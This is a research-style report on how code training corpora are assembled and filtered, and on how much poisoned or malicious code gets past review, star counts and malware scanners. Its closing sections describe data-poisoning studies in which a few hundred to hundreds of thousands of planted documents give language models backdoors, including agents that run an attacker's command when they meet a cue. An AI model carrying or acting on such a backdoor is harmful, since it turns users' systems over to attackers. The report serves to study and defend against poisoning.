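Poisoned code in a public repository can affect a model only if a corpus builder selects it for training. If builders took only code that a second person had reviewed, attackers would gain little by putting poisoned code in their own repositories. The builders who have described their methods mostly use other criteria, such as a file's licence, its format and whether the corpus already has a copy.

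### The Stack v2

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI models for code, calls The Stack v2 "the current industry standard". A newer version came out in 2026, but The Stack v2 is still the best-documented example of how a builder turns an archive into training data.

Because BigCode used only the latest archived commit on each repository's main branch, code that a maintainer had removed before the archive's visit stayed out, even if it was still in the project's history. Lozhkov and colleagues then reduced the collection in several steps:

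- They kept files with permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, and files with no licence at all. They left out commercial licences and copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms.
- They removed files that make poor examples of programming, such as machine-generated code and data stored in code files. Fifteen volunteers also looked through about 1,000 types of file and rejected 130 of them.
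- They sorted near-identical files into groups and kept one from each, preferring repositories with more forks and more stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of likes.
- They ran a malware scanner, which removed fewer than one file in 10,000.
- They let developers opt out until 20 November 2023. Requests from 91 users and organisations led them to delete 1,561 repositories.

None of these steps depended on whether anyone besides the author had read the code, so a student's homework could enter on the same terms as a carefully reviewed library. The licence rule even excluded some well-reviewed code. It rules out most of the Linux kernel, whose reviewers stopped the University of Minnesota's faulty patches, because the kernel has a copyleft licence.

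Approval did count in one small part of the dataset. BigCode wanted its models to learn from code review, so it also collected pull requests and the reviewers' comments. It started with about 300 million pull requests and dropped those that nobody had approved or merged, as well as those opened by bots. It also limited the number from each repository so that large projects would not dominate. The remaining 3.3 million or so supplied about 2% of the largest model's training data (19.5 billion of 913 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes).

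Even there, the rule was a weak test of review, because either approval or merging was enough. A developer who merged their own pull request without anyone else's review would have met it. The rule also had no effect on the ordinary source files, which made up about 85% of the tokens. If maintainers rejected a change, BigCode left out the pull request, but the same code could still enter the training data from the main branch of the contributor's own fork.

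### What changed in The Stack v3

Lozhkov and other researchers at Hugging Face published The Stack v3 in 2026. Its training set holds about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, roughly nine times the token count Hugging Face gives for the previous version. The researchers used Software Heritage's list of repositories and a public log of GitHub activity to decide what to download. They then fetched the code from GitHub itself instead of relying on Software Heritage's copies as before, and finished downloading on 7 August 2025.

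The Stack v3, like its predecessor, includes code only from the latest commit on the main branch. It includes forks only if they had at least five stars, which probably excludes most forks made just to propose a change. A maintainer's rejection is therefore more likely to keep code out of The Stack v3 than out of its predecessor.

In another way, maintainers' approval counts for less than before, because The Stack v3 contains no pull requests. Hugging Face recorded how many pull requests were open in each repository when the crawler visited, but this number does not show how much review a project does. A project may have none open because it handles every submission promptly or because it has never received one.

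Hugging Face does not list a malware scan among its processing steps, and it warns that the dataset "may contain malicious code". Its other changes mostly concern duplicates. The earlier pipeline compared files only within each programming language, while the new one compares files across all languages. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* also reports that a bug made The Stack v2 discard more files than intended.

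When several repositories contain near-identical files, the training set keeps only the file from the repository with the most stars. This can help maintainers, because a popular project's own version is usually kept over a slightly altered copy in an obscure repository. But most files have no near-identical version in a popular repository. The first three repositories in the dataset's online preview are a training exercise, a practice project for a website menu and a music survey, and none of them had a star or a fork.

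Nobody has measured how much of the corpus a second person reviewed, but two datasets allow a rough estimate. BigCode's 2023 data included closed pull requests from about 24 million repositories, and two years later Hugging Face downloaded 224 million repositories. Even if the number of repositories with a closed pull request had doubled by then, nearly four in five of those Hugging Face downloaded would never have had one.

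The reviewed share of the code is probably higher than the reviewed share of repositories, because large projects contain more files and are more likely to use pull requests. Some projects also review changes outside pull requests, as kernel developers do by email. But closed pull requests include ones that maintainers rejected and ones that their own authors merged.

### Other open corpora

Builders of other large collections have made similar choices:

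| Collection | Where the code came from | How the builders used stars | Where they required approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2 | Software Heritage's archive as of September 2023 | To choose among near-identical files | For pull requests only |
| The Stack v3 | GitHub, up to August 2025 | To choose among near-identical files and exclude most forks | Nowhere |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1 | GitHub | No use described | No requirement described |
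| UltraData-Code | GitHub, up to October 2025 | To rank near-identical files | No requirement described |
| daVinci-LLM's own crawl | GitHub | To exclude repositories with fewer than ten stars | No requirement described |

NVIDIA, a chip company that also trains AI models, made the Nemotron datasets. It filtered the first version by licence, using a stricter list than BigCode's. It also removed duplicates and applied quality rules from OpenCoder, an open project for training code models. These rules are meant to remove files that would teach a model little. NVIDIA made a later version, *Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3*, for its Nemotron 3 models. Its preview includes a style sheet from a folder called "homework", so coursework evidently gets into this collection too.

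In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with about 192 million public repositories and kept files from about 85 million after their first checks. They then examined the content of each file more closely than most corpus builders do. An AI model labelled 50,000 sample files in each of 11 programming languages, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller models to sort the rest. They selected files that solve a computational problem and are reasonably well written.

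A small model scored 7.8 percentage points higher on a standard coding test when Tu and colleagues continued its training on the selected files instead of the unselected ones. Results like this are a strong reason to adopt a filter, but the test only measured whether the model could write working code. A quality score can improve training and still give no information about whether the code's author meant harm.

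Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built the small research model daVinci-LLM, came closest to using other developers' opinions. *DAVINCI-LLM* reports that they crawled only repositories with at least ten stars, to keep those with "demonstrated community adoption". Their crawl supplied 31% of the tokens in their pool of code (187 billion of 598 billion). Most of the rest came from NVIDIA's first dataset, for which they mention no minimum number of stars.

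A growing part of the code in training data is written by AI models rather than taken directly from repositories. About 29% of daVinci-LLM's code pool consisted of questions and answers that an AI model had written about short pieces of code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes several other kinds of AI-written material in the training data of its model, Soofi S, including critiques of real code, rewritten versions of it and translations into other programming languages. A maintainer may have approved the original code, but not the material an AI model produced from it.

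The largest source of code in the first phase of Soofi S's training was a collection of web pages, including tutorials, blog posts and answers to programming questions. Droste and colleagues used this collection three times, and it made up about 38% of the code in that phase. Code on a web page may have had an editor or attentive readers, but it can be published without a maintainer's approval. Even a complete record of which repository files had been reviewed would therefore have covered only part of the code this model was trained on.

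### Merged pull requests and records of review

AI developers also train coding models on tasks in which an agent fixes a bug or adds a feature in an existing project. Maintainers could have more influence on this kind of data, since a merged pull request provides a realistic task and a solution that maintainers accepted. SWE-bench, a well-known 2023 test of coding agents, took its tasks from merged pull requests in 12 popular Python projects.

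Similar training datasets may not all have the same origin. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-SFT-SWE-v3* (2026), for example, contains records of AI agents working on "SWE-Bench style tasks". That phrase describes the form of the tasks, not whether a maintainer merged the original solutions. Even where a maintainer did, a model trained on these records learns largely from the steps the agents took, which may differ from the code the project accepted.

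Corpus builders could use review records for ordinary source code too. BigCode has already shown that builders can match pull requests with the files they changed, on a scale of hundreds of millions. They could use the same public records to mark code approved by someone other than its author, then give it more weight or train only on that code.

Such a filter would have serious drawbacks. It would remove good code by people who work alone, including the many sole maintainers of popular packages. It would miss reviews done by email unless the builder collected them separately. It would also let through code approved by careless reviewers or sock puppets, and code that had changed since its approval.

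Corpus builders who want as much code as possible have little reason to accept those drawbacks unless reviewed code also produces better models or they are worried about poisoning. Giving reviewed code extra weight would be less drastic than excluding everything else. It would reduce the influence of unreviewed code on average, but the poisoned files would still be in the corpus.

### Stars as a substitute for review

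Star counts are much easier to collect than review records, so they are a tempting substitute. Requiring a minimum number of stars removes a huge number of repositories that only their owners have looked at. Many of the repositories infected in the PolinRider campaign would probably fall below even a low threshold, since most were personal.

People star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation, often after seeing only its description, so a star doesn't mean that someone has read the code. Popular projects can also have a single maintainer, as about half of the most downloaded npm packages do. And if an attacker breaks into a respected developer's account, their repositories keep the stars they earned before the attack.

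Some stars are also fake. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, built a tool called StarScout to look for them in records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. These records contained 326 million stars. The tool searches for two patterns:

- One is an account that stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else.
- The other is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories within short periods, as accounts under one seller's control might.

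StarScout flagged about 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Fake accounts also star well-known projects, apparently to look normal, so a flagged star does not mean that the repository's owner bought it. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fake stars arrived in a burst and formed a substantial part of the total. This left 3.81 million stars from 301,000 accounts, in 18,617 repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns. The study's two best-known figures, 6.0 million stars and 18,617 repositories, come from different stages of the analysis.

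Outsiders cannot check directly whether a star is genuine, so the researchers tested StarScout in two indirect ways. They first ran it on a known malware campaign that had used fake stars, where it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. They then checked whether the repositories it had flagged still existed on GitHub. About 90% of those with suspected campaigns were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were unusual, though it does not prove that each one had fake stars.

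He and colleagues concluded that most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware repositories. They inferred this partly from the repositories' names, because GitHub's activity records do not preserve the contents of deleted repositories. Many were named as if they contained pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency trading bots. Similar repositories that were still online contained malware, which makes the inference plausible. In a random sample of 299 surviving repositories, excluding those that had trended on GitHub or had linked packages, 31% were spam or attempts to trick people into downloading something harmful.

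One malicious repository in the study posed as a blockchain project and stole cryptocurrency from people who ran it. The researchers suspected that at least 109 of its 111 stars were fake. A corpus builder who relied on star counts would have taken it for a moderately popular project.

Fake stars made up no more than about 1% of all GitHub stars in any month, but they were much more common among repositories rapidly gaining popularity. At the peak in July 2024, 3,499 repositories with suspected campaigns made up almost 17% of all those that gained at least 50 stars that month. Selecting recently popular repositories can therefore raise the proportion of suspicious ones, even as it greatly reduces the total number of unreviewed repositories. The 17% figure is not an estimate of their share in a corpus, because a star threshold would also let in many older projects.

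Other findings are more reassuring. About 84% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days, so an occasional crawl would have missed many of them if GitHub deleted them soon afterwards. Only 229 had linked packages in a registry, and most of those packages had no known users among other open-source projects. The researchers found no evidence that attackers had used fake stars to win maintainers' trust, the way Jia Tan used good patches.

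A builder could use a tool like StarScout to discount suspicious stars, or wait to see which repositories GitHub removes. Either would make star counts a more reliable measure of popularity, but the counts would still not show who had reviewed the code.

### Code that stays in a snapshot

When maintainers remove poisoned code from the main branch, they protect people who download the project afterwards, but the old file stays in existing snapshots and in every copy of the dataset that other developers have downloaded.

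Whether a corpus includes poisoned code can depend on the date of its snapshot, as the xz attack shows. BigCode used Software Heritage's archive as it stood in September 2023, more than five months before the malicious files entered xz's repository. Hugging Face finished its crawl in August 2025, long after the project had cleaned its main branch. Neither snapshot fell in the 34 days when the files were there undiscovered. But copies that other people made during the attack may still be online, and their owners may not have cleaned them.

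Less famous attacks can last much longer. PolinRider may have begun in February 2025, about six months before Hugging Face finished downloading, but researchers didn't publish their first count of affected repositories until March 2026. If attackers altered a repository before the crawl and its owner repaired it afterward, The Stack v3 would contain the altered version. The dataset records the name and commit of every repository, so a builder could remove those known to be affected, but this would not help with attacks that nobody has discovered.

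Dataset builders remove some code after publishing a dataset. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* lets developers check whether their code is in the collection and ask for its removal, which takes effect in a later release. BigCode's *The Stack v2* has a similar process, and its users must agree to update their copies. But BigCode cannot make them retrain models already trained on the old version.

The original dataset from 2022 is also still changing. According to BigCode's *The Stack*, version 1.3 leaves out repositories whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026 and repositories belonging to users and organisations that are no longer on GitHub. The second rule may remove some malicious repositories whose owners GitHub has banned, along with honest work by people who closed their accounts. It does not remove malicious code from the repository of a victim who is still on GitHub.

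Opting out is also a clumsy way to correct a single poisoned file. BigCode and Hugging Face remove whole repositories, so a maintainer would have to withdraw all of a project's code over a problem the project had already fixed. Contributors may also lack the authority to opt out. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion among developers of the NixOS operating system, one contributor wanted to withdraw the organisation's repositories but wasn't authorised to.

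A more useful service for keeping out poisoned code would let maintainers report a specific file or commit, and let dataset builders replace it with the corrected version. Builders would have to check the reports, because an attacker could otherwise use false reports to get good code removed. They would also need to notify everyone who had downloaded the affected dataset, including companies that had already trained models on it.

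### What closed developers disclose

Some companies, as well as researchers, use open corpora. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* names NVIDIA and the software company JetBrains among those that trained models on earlier versions of The Stack. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), a study of hidden vulnerabilities and licensing risks in training data, describes the second version as widely used in both academic and commercial work.

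Much less is public about the training data of the leading closed models. Qin and colleagues place OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini in the "most opaque tier" of AI models because outsiders can use them only through the companies' services. They put Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek in a middle group, whose developers publish the finished models but withhold important details of the training data, such as its contents and their proportions.

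Despite this secrecy, closed developers may scan code more thoroughly than the builders of open corpora, pay for private code or give extra weight to projects with good review. They have more money for such checks and a commercial reason to avoid a public failure. But unless these companies describe their methods, a maintainer cannot know whether approving or rejecting a change affects what their models learn.

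## How much poisoned code sits undetected in public repositories

Nobody can directly count undetected poisoned code, because anything a researcher finds is no longer undetected. Researchers can search a collection of repositories and count what they find, which gives a minimum for that collection at that time. To estimate what they missed, they need the search tool's recall, the share of malicious items it catches. They can measure recall only on known malicious code, and the rest is probably harder to catch.

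Published figures for malicious repositories on GitHub range from a few hundred to millions. Some include only repositories confirmed as malicious within a sample, while others include everything attackers uploaded over several months, or every project whose description sounds like malware. Nearly all are for malware, so they give little information about planted vulnerabilities or code meant to influence a model.

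### A search of 120,000 repositories

Zhao and colleagues found 564 malicious repositories among 120,000, a useful starting point because people checked each one. Their tool, MalTotal, first looks for functions that malware commonly uses, such as those that run commands, open network connections or read files. It then traces backwards through the program to collect the code that affects each of these functions. Finally, an AI model, DeepSeek-V3, assesses whether these extracts are malicious. Using only extracts kept model fees to about $338 for a search of 7.3 million files.

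MalTotal flagged 1,553 repositories. Two security researchers reviewed them independently, and a more senior expert settled disagreements. They sorted the repositories into three groups:

- 502 were false alarms, mainly legitimate tools that behave like malware, such as programs for controlling a computer remotely.
- 487 stated in their own descriptions that they were for security research, authorised break-in tests or malware collection.
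- 564 were malicious and previously unknown.

The 564 malicious repositories make up about 0.47% of the sample, or one in 213. The reviewers included only repositories with clear malicious intent, so they may have left out some doubtful cases that were malicious. Of the 564, 73 stole credentials and 71 directly ran a harmful program. The researchers reported all of them to GitHub.

The 487 openly labelled repositories do not count as poisoned code, because their owners did not publish them to do harm. A corpus builder who wanted to exclude all malware, whatever its purpose, would have to remove these too, for a total of 1,051 repositories, or 0.88% of the sample.

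The share of malicious repositories on GitHub as a whole could be much lower than 0.47%, because Zhao and colleagues chose repositories that were especially likely to be malicious. They took them from the data of StarScout, the tool for detecting fake stars, and most repositories on GitHub have probably never had a fake star. The sample therefore doesn't justify applying the 0.47% to GitHub's 630 million projects, which would give about three million malicious repositories.

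Other features of the sample could make the share too low. The StarScout list contained 186,000 repositories, but Zhao and colleagues could download and prepare only about 120,000. GitHub had probably deleted many of the others, and it is most likely to delete malicious ones. The list also leaves out malicious repositories without fake stars. For example, the owners of the repositories altered in the PolinRider campaign, which The Hacker News described, had no reason to buy any.

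Many of the 120,000 repositories in the sample could also be ordinary popular projects. The list had about seven times as many repositories as the 26,254 in which He and colleagues reported suspected fake stars, perhaps because it included every repository that a suspected account had starred.

A random sample would avoid most of these problems and might take no more work to scan. If one repository in 10,000 were malicious, a random sample of 120,000 would contain about 12 malicious repositories. That is too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that the true share was far below 0.47%.

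A large company could afford the model fees for scanning a whole corpus. At the same cost per repository, MalTotal could check the 173 million repositories in The Stack v3's training set for about $490,000. Human review would be much harder, because people would have to examine about 2.2 million repositories if MalTotal flagged them at the same rate as before. A builder could instead remove every flagged repository, but would lose some legitimate software.

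### How much the scanners miss

Zhao and colleagues measured the recall of MalTotal and eight older tools on packages and repositories already known to be malicious. The table shows the percentage each tool caught, with a dash where they did not test it on a language.

| Tool | Python | JavaScript | Go | Java | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalTotal | 96.9 | 88.9 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| MalGuard | 94.0 | – | – | – | – |
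| GuardDog | 92.9 | 84.3 | – | – | – |
| Amalfi | – | 84.3 | – | – | – |
| MalTracker | – | 66.7 | – | – | – |
| SAP | 53.3 | 46.6 | – | – | – |
| Bandit4Mal | 18.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Application Inspector | 17.2 | 64.7 | 43.0 | 54.7 | 63.6 |
| OSSGadget | 9.0 | 66.8 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 28.7 |

A count of malicious code means little unless we know the recall of the tool that produced it. With a recall of 9%, OSSGadget would miss about ten malicious Python packages for each one it found. MalGuard would miss about one for every 16 it found. For Application Inspector and Bandit4Mal, the researchers who compared the tools counted only the most serious and confident alerts, which lowers recall.

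MalTotal's recall averaged about 90% across the five languages. If its recall was the same in the search of 120,000 repositories, it missed about 60 malicious ones. It probably missed more, because the test contained only malware that somebody had already found.

This estimate is also uncertain because the test didn't include C or C++, which make up the largest group of finds. They account for 200 of the 564 malicious repositories, so MalTotal's recall is unknown for the languages that make up more than a third of its finds. For Go, Java and PHP, the test included only 75 to 143 malicious examples per language, so those percentages are less certain than the ones for Python and JavaScript.

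An AI model might also do well in such a test because its training data included the same malware. To check this, Zhao and colleagues tested MalTotal on 260 malicious packages released after DeepSeek-V3. It still caught about 93% of them in both Python and JavaScript, so memory does not explain most of its success. But somebody had already recognised these packages as malicious too.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was between 93% and 99% in the test, depending on the language, but only 68% in the search, even counting the openly labelled research repositories as correct. Malicious code made up between a third and a half of the test but only a tiny part of the search, so there were far more harmless projects that could set off false alarms. The lower precision doesn't mean that recall fell too, but it shows that test results can be a poor guide to how a tool performs on GitHub.

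MalTotal can also miss malware in a package that a project relies on, as in the event-stream attack, because it examines only the project's own code. It cannot follow a program's behaviour from one programming language into another, and text hidden in the code could mislead its AI model. Its search is based on the functions that malware uses, so it does not test for planted vulnerabilities or for examples that affect only a model trained on them.

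### What The Stack v2's malware scan could recognise

BigCode scanned far more files for The Stack v2, but less closely. Lozhkov and colleagues report that the scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. They used ClamAV, a free antivirus program, with extra signatures from SaneSecurity, which are patterns that each identify a known piece or type of malware. They left out those that SaneSecurity rated likely to cause false alarms.

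Signature scanning is fast and works well on malware that attackers have copied without much change. It can't recognise a new program that nobody has written a signature for, and it may miss an old one that an attacker has altered. Planted vulnerabilities and code designed to influence a model normally have no signature.

The scan's results depended heavily on the signatures available. One signature for VBScript, an old Microsoft scripting language, accounted for a fifth of the files removed. The scan flagged text and HTML files most often. Two of the ten most frequent signatures were for spam, which suggests that at least 2,389 of the removed files were not malware.

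Python was not among the ten most flagged languages in the scan of The Stack v2, so the scan flagged at most 547 Python files, fewer than one in 100,000. Yet Python was the second most common language among the malicious repositories that Zhao and colleagues identified, and scans of PyPI regularly find new malware. It seems more likely that the scan was bad at recognising Python malware than that The Stack v2 contained very little of it.

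BigCode's quality filters may have removed some malware by accident. They excluded files with long stretches of encoded data, which is a poor example of programming and which attackers sometimes use to hide malicious code. The filters would do little to stop the readable poisoned examples needed to influence a model.

The scan used signatures from 16 November 2023, ten weeks after the date of the archive. Antivirus companies have since learned to recognise more malware, including some that was already on GitHub in 2023. Scanning the same files again with current signatures would show how much of that malware the first scan missed. The count would still be a minimum, but it would directly measure code that had gone undetected in a real training corpus.

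The scan's 0.009% and the MalTotal search's 0.47% use different units. BigCode counted files, while Zhao and colleagues counted repositories, which contained about 61 files each on average. If each of the 564 malicious repositories had only one malicious file, they would make up about 0.008% of the 7.3 million files searched. This is probably close to the scan's figure by coincidence, because the samples and methods were so different, but a change of unit can easily make the problem look 50 times larger.

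### The 100,000 cloned repositories

Zhao and colleagues introduce their work by citing larger counts from other researchers of more than 100,000 repositories in one malware campaign and 9,294 educational repositories with malicious content. Neither count is an estimate of undetected poisoned code.

Apiiro's *Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found on GitHub* (2024) reports more than 100,000 malicious repositories found between November 2023 and February 2024. Attackers copied existing projects, mostly little-known tools such as bots for social networks, and added malware that steals passwords. They uploaded the copies under the original names and automatically forked each one thousands of times. Apiiro counted a repository as malicious if it contained code similar to the campaign's known malware.

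The attackers made the 100,000 "infected" repositories themselves by copying genuine projects rather than breaking into them, so the maintainers of the originals never had a chance to reject the malicious code. Apiiro, which sells software for detecting such code, did not publish a false alarm rate.

Apiiro also mentioned millions of repositories, the figure Dark Reading used in its headline, *Millions of Malicious Repositories Flood GitHub*. This larger figure includes repositories that GitHub had already removed, usually within a few hours. Apiiro estimated that about 1%, or thousands, survived. GitHub deleted most of the malicious repositories after Apiiro reported them, but the campaign continued.

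The few malicious copies that stay online for a long time matter most for training data, because an archive is more likely to copy them. Suppose 99 of 100 malicious copies last six hours and one lasts a year. That one copy accounts for about 94% of the total time the 100 copies spend online.

The Stack v3's rules on forks and near-identical files would remove many of the surviving copies. The rules work less well when the original project has few stars, as many of the copied projects did, or when the attacker has bought stars.

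More recent campaigns have also lasted a long time. The blog post *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub* describes a script that found 40,000 frequently updated repositories, of which 10,000 matched the pattern of one campaign. Some had been online for over a year. About a month later, a follow-up, *What does GitHub's security team even do?*, reported that searches for a similar pattern still returned between 111 and about 4,400 results.

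These repositories were dangerous to people who downloaded them, but probably did little to poison training data. The malware was in a compressed archive, which code corpora generally leave out, so someone building a corpus would have collected mostly a copy of somebody else's genuine code.

Reports of how fast attackers add repositories are even harder to turn into a total, because the number online at any moment also depends on how long each repository stays up. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, reports a new malicious repository every 30 seconds on GitHub and Hugging Face, or 2,880 a day. At that rate, about 2,900 would be online at a time if they stayed up for one day on average, and about 86,000 if they stayed up for 30 days.

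### The 9,294 educational repositories

The second figure comes from *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* by Masud and Faloutsos (2024), who searched GitHub for projects described as being for educational purposes only and found about 35,200. They then gave ChatGPT each project's title, description and README file (its introductory page) and asked whether the project was malicious. They accepted an answer only if ChatGPT gave the same one twice.

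ChatGPT labelled projects using only their owners' descriptions, not the code, so a page that described a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, could be enough for a project to be labelled malware. Masud and Faloutsos did not check whether the programs worked, leaving that to future work.

The share of malicious projects is also unclear. The usual figure is 26% (9,294 of 35,200). But the researchers had ChatGPT classify only the roughly 22,200 projects that had both a description and a README file, and 42% of those were labeled malicious. When the researchers checked 100 of the malicious labels by hand, 85 were correct. If that rate holds for the rest, about 7,900 of the 9,294 were malicious in the study's sense.

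The MalTotal search would probably not count most of these projects as malicious, because Zhao and colleagues excluded repositories openly described as research or testing tools. A criminal claiming an educational purpose could write the same description as an honest teacher. The study is good evidence that GitHub hosts thousands of openly described hacking tools, which a model trained on GitHub may learn from, but it is weak evidence about hidden attacks because its method depends on the owner describing the harmful function.

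Lists of malware need careful checking even when they are based on more than a project's description. To build their test, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 553 Java, PHP and Go repositories that an earlier project had identified as malware, and kept only 298. Some of the rest were false alarms, and others contained Android malware, which MalTotal doesn't support.

### A worked estimate for The Stack v2

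The Stack v2 scan can give a rough estimate of what it missed if one assumes a recall. Suppose the corpus originally contained N malicious files and the scan caught a share r of them. The number found, F, is then r × N, so the original total was F/r. Subtracting the F files that BigCode removed leaves F(1−r)/r. With F = 59,442, the results are:

| Assumed recall (r) | Malicious files left | Share of the 654 million files |
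|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 6,600 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 59,442 | 0.009% |
| 0.1 | About 535,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | About 5.9 million | 0.9% |

BigCode did not report the scan's recall, so nobody knows which row is closest. The older tools that Zhao and colleagues tested had recalls between 9% and 94%, which makes the middle two rows plausible. But they did not test ClamAV, and they ran the tools on whole packages and repositories, not single files.

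The calculation assumes that every file the scan removed was malicious. If only half were, the estimates would halve, to about 267,000 undetected files at a recall of 0.1. At least some of the 59,442 removed files probably should not count as malware, because they matched spam signatures.

It also assumes that the measured recall holds for the mix of malware in the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 100 old malicious files and 100 new ones, and a scanner catches 90 of the old and 10 of the new. Its true recall is 50%, and it has missed 100 files. If its makers had tested it only on old malware, they would believe its recall was 90% and estimate that it had missed about 11 files.

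The formula doesn't work for code that a scanner can't recognise at all. If recall and the number of finds are both zero, any number of malicious files could remain. This is roughly the case for planted vulnerabilities and code aimed at models, so the estimates in the table cover only malware.

Researchers could estimate recall better by running two scanners with different detection methods on the same files. Suppose the first finds 100 malicious files, the second finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The first scanner caught half of the second one's finds, which suggests it catches half of all the malware and that there are about 200 malicious files. The two scanners together found 140, leaving about 60 undetected.

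This method works only if the scanners make different mistakes. If both find the same easy cases, the overlap is larger and the estimate of what they missed is too low. Masud and Faloutsos ran the same AI model twice, which gives almost no information about what it misses. The two runs nearly always agreed, but both could have made the same mistakes.

### Planted flaws in reviewed projects

Most of the malware in these counts was probably in repositories where only the owner decides what to accept, so the counts are a poor guide to how many flaws attackers have planted in projects where maintainers review changes. No comparable count of those flaws seems to exist.

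Counts of attempts, such as the 61,764 repositories in the pull request campaign that TechRadar reported, do not measure how much poisoned code sits undetected in public repositories, because they do not separate the changes maintainers accepted from those they rejected.

*Anomalicious* (2021) illustrates how few known malicious commits researchers have to work with. It describes a tool that looks for unusual commits in a project's history. To test the tool, the researchers needed repositories with a known malicious commit still available on GitHub. They used 15, and the same malware had infected 13 of them.

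The tool flagged the malicious commit in eight of the 15 repositories, a recall of 53%. Even if the cases had been unrelated, with so few of them the true recall could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The tool might therefore miss anywhere from less than one to almost three malicious commits for each one it finds. The malicious commits in this sample installed or referred to malware, which should make them easier to recognise than a small flaw made to look like an accident.

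To estimate how common planted flaws are, reviewers could examine a random sample of changes that maintainers have accepted. If they checked n changes and found no planted flaws, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 changes. If they worked at the pace of the Linux kernel developers who re-reviewed the University of Minnesota's commits, this would take more than two and a half years.

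AI models could make an audit of public repositories much faster, but researchers would first have to measure how many flaws the models miss, which they could do by planting known flaws in private copies of real projects. This test would show how well the models find flaws, but not whether a flaw in a real project was deliberate.

Jia Tan deliberately added what looked like a typing error to xz's build settings. If that had been the only harmful change, a developer who found it would probably have taken it for an honest mistake and corrected it.

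## How little poisoned code is enough to change a model

Until 2025, researchers usually measured data poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled. A bigger corpus is safer if the attacker must poison a fixed share of it, say 0.1%, to change the model, because that takes more poisoned code. But if a fixed number of poisoned files is enough, a bigger corpus gives no protection, and a filter such as maintainers' review has to catch nearly all of them.

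### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which gives evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed to change a model is nearly constant across model sizes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, a stage called pretraining. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's ordinary training text. In the main comparison, the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

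The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain cue. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The extra clean text in the larger models' training data did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, or about one token in 620,000.

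The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They taught the model Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a cue. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The pretraining experiments did not test harmful code or models as large as the leading commercial ones, or whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In its summary, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing harmful code, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the study makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents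 could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

A modern code corpus would also dilute the poison much further. In The Stack v3, which has 4.9 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same average length would make up about one token in 12 million.

### A harmful behaviour needed far more

A year later, a partly overlapping team tested a harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text that included poisoned documents, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue an attacker's command when it encountered a cue.

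The table shows results for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document, measured after all the later training. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if it produced the harmful command at least once.

| Poisoned documents | Share of the training text | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00005% to 0.0003% | 0% in all five tests |
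| 2,500 | 0.0005% to 0.003% | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% to 0.07% | 0.6% to 20.8% |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% to 92.7% |

The ranges cover different model sizes and two kinds of cue. The 92.7% comes from the largest model with the more effective cue. On a single try, that model produced the command 50.9% of the time. An attacker may get many tries because an agent handles many requests, but 92.7% is not the chance that any one request produces the command.

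The number of documents needed evidently depends on the behaviour, because 250 were enough for gibberish but had no measurable effect in this experiment. The experiment does not show whether the number needed for a harmful command stays constant as the corpus grows. In the main tests, every model had the same amount of training text, so 0.1% was always about 500,000 documents.

If the effect depends on the share of training tokens that are poisoned, poisoning the code corpus The Stack v3 at the same rate would take about 4.9 billion tokens. If it depends on the number of poisoned tokens, 100 million might be enough, or about 0.002% of the corpus.

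The smaller tests can't settle the question either. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of requests for the middle-sized model and 0.8% for the largest, which had a bigger training corpus. That fits the idea that the share of poisoned documents matters, but each figure comes from a single training run. When Hu and colleagues repeated one of their main tests on the middle-sized model, the success rate varied from 24% to 84%.

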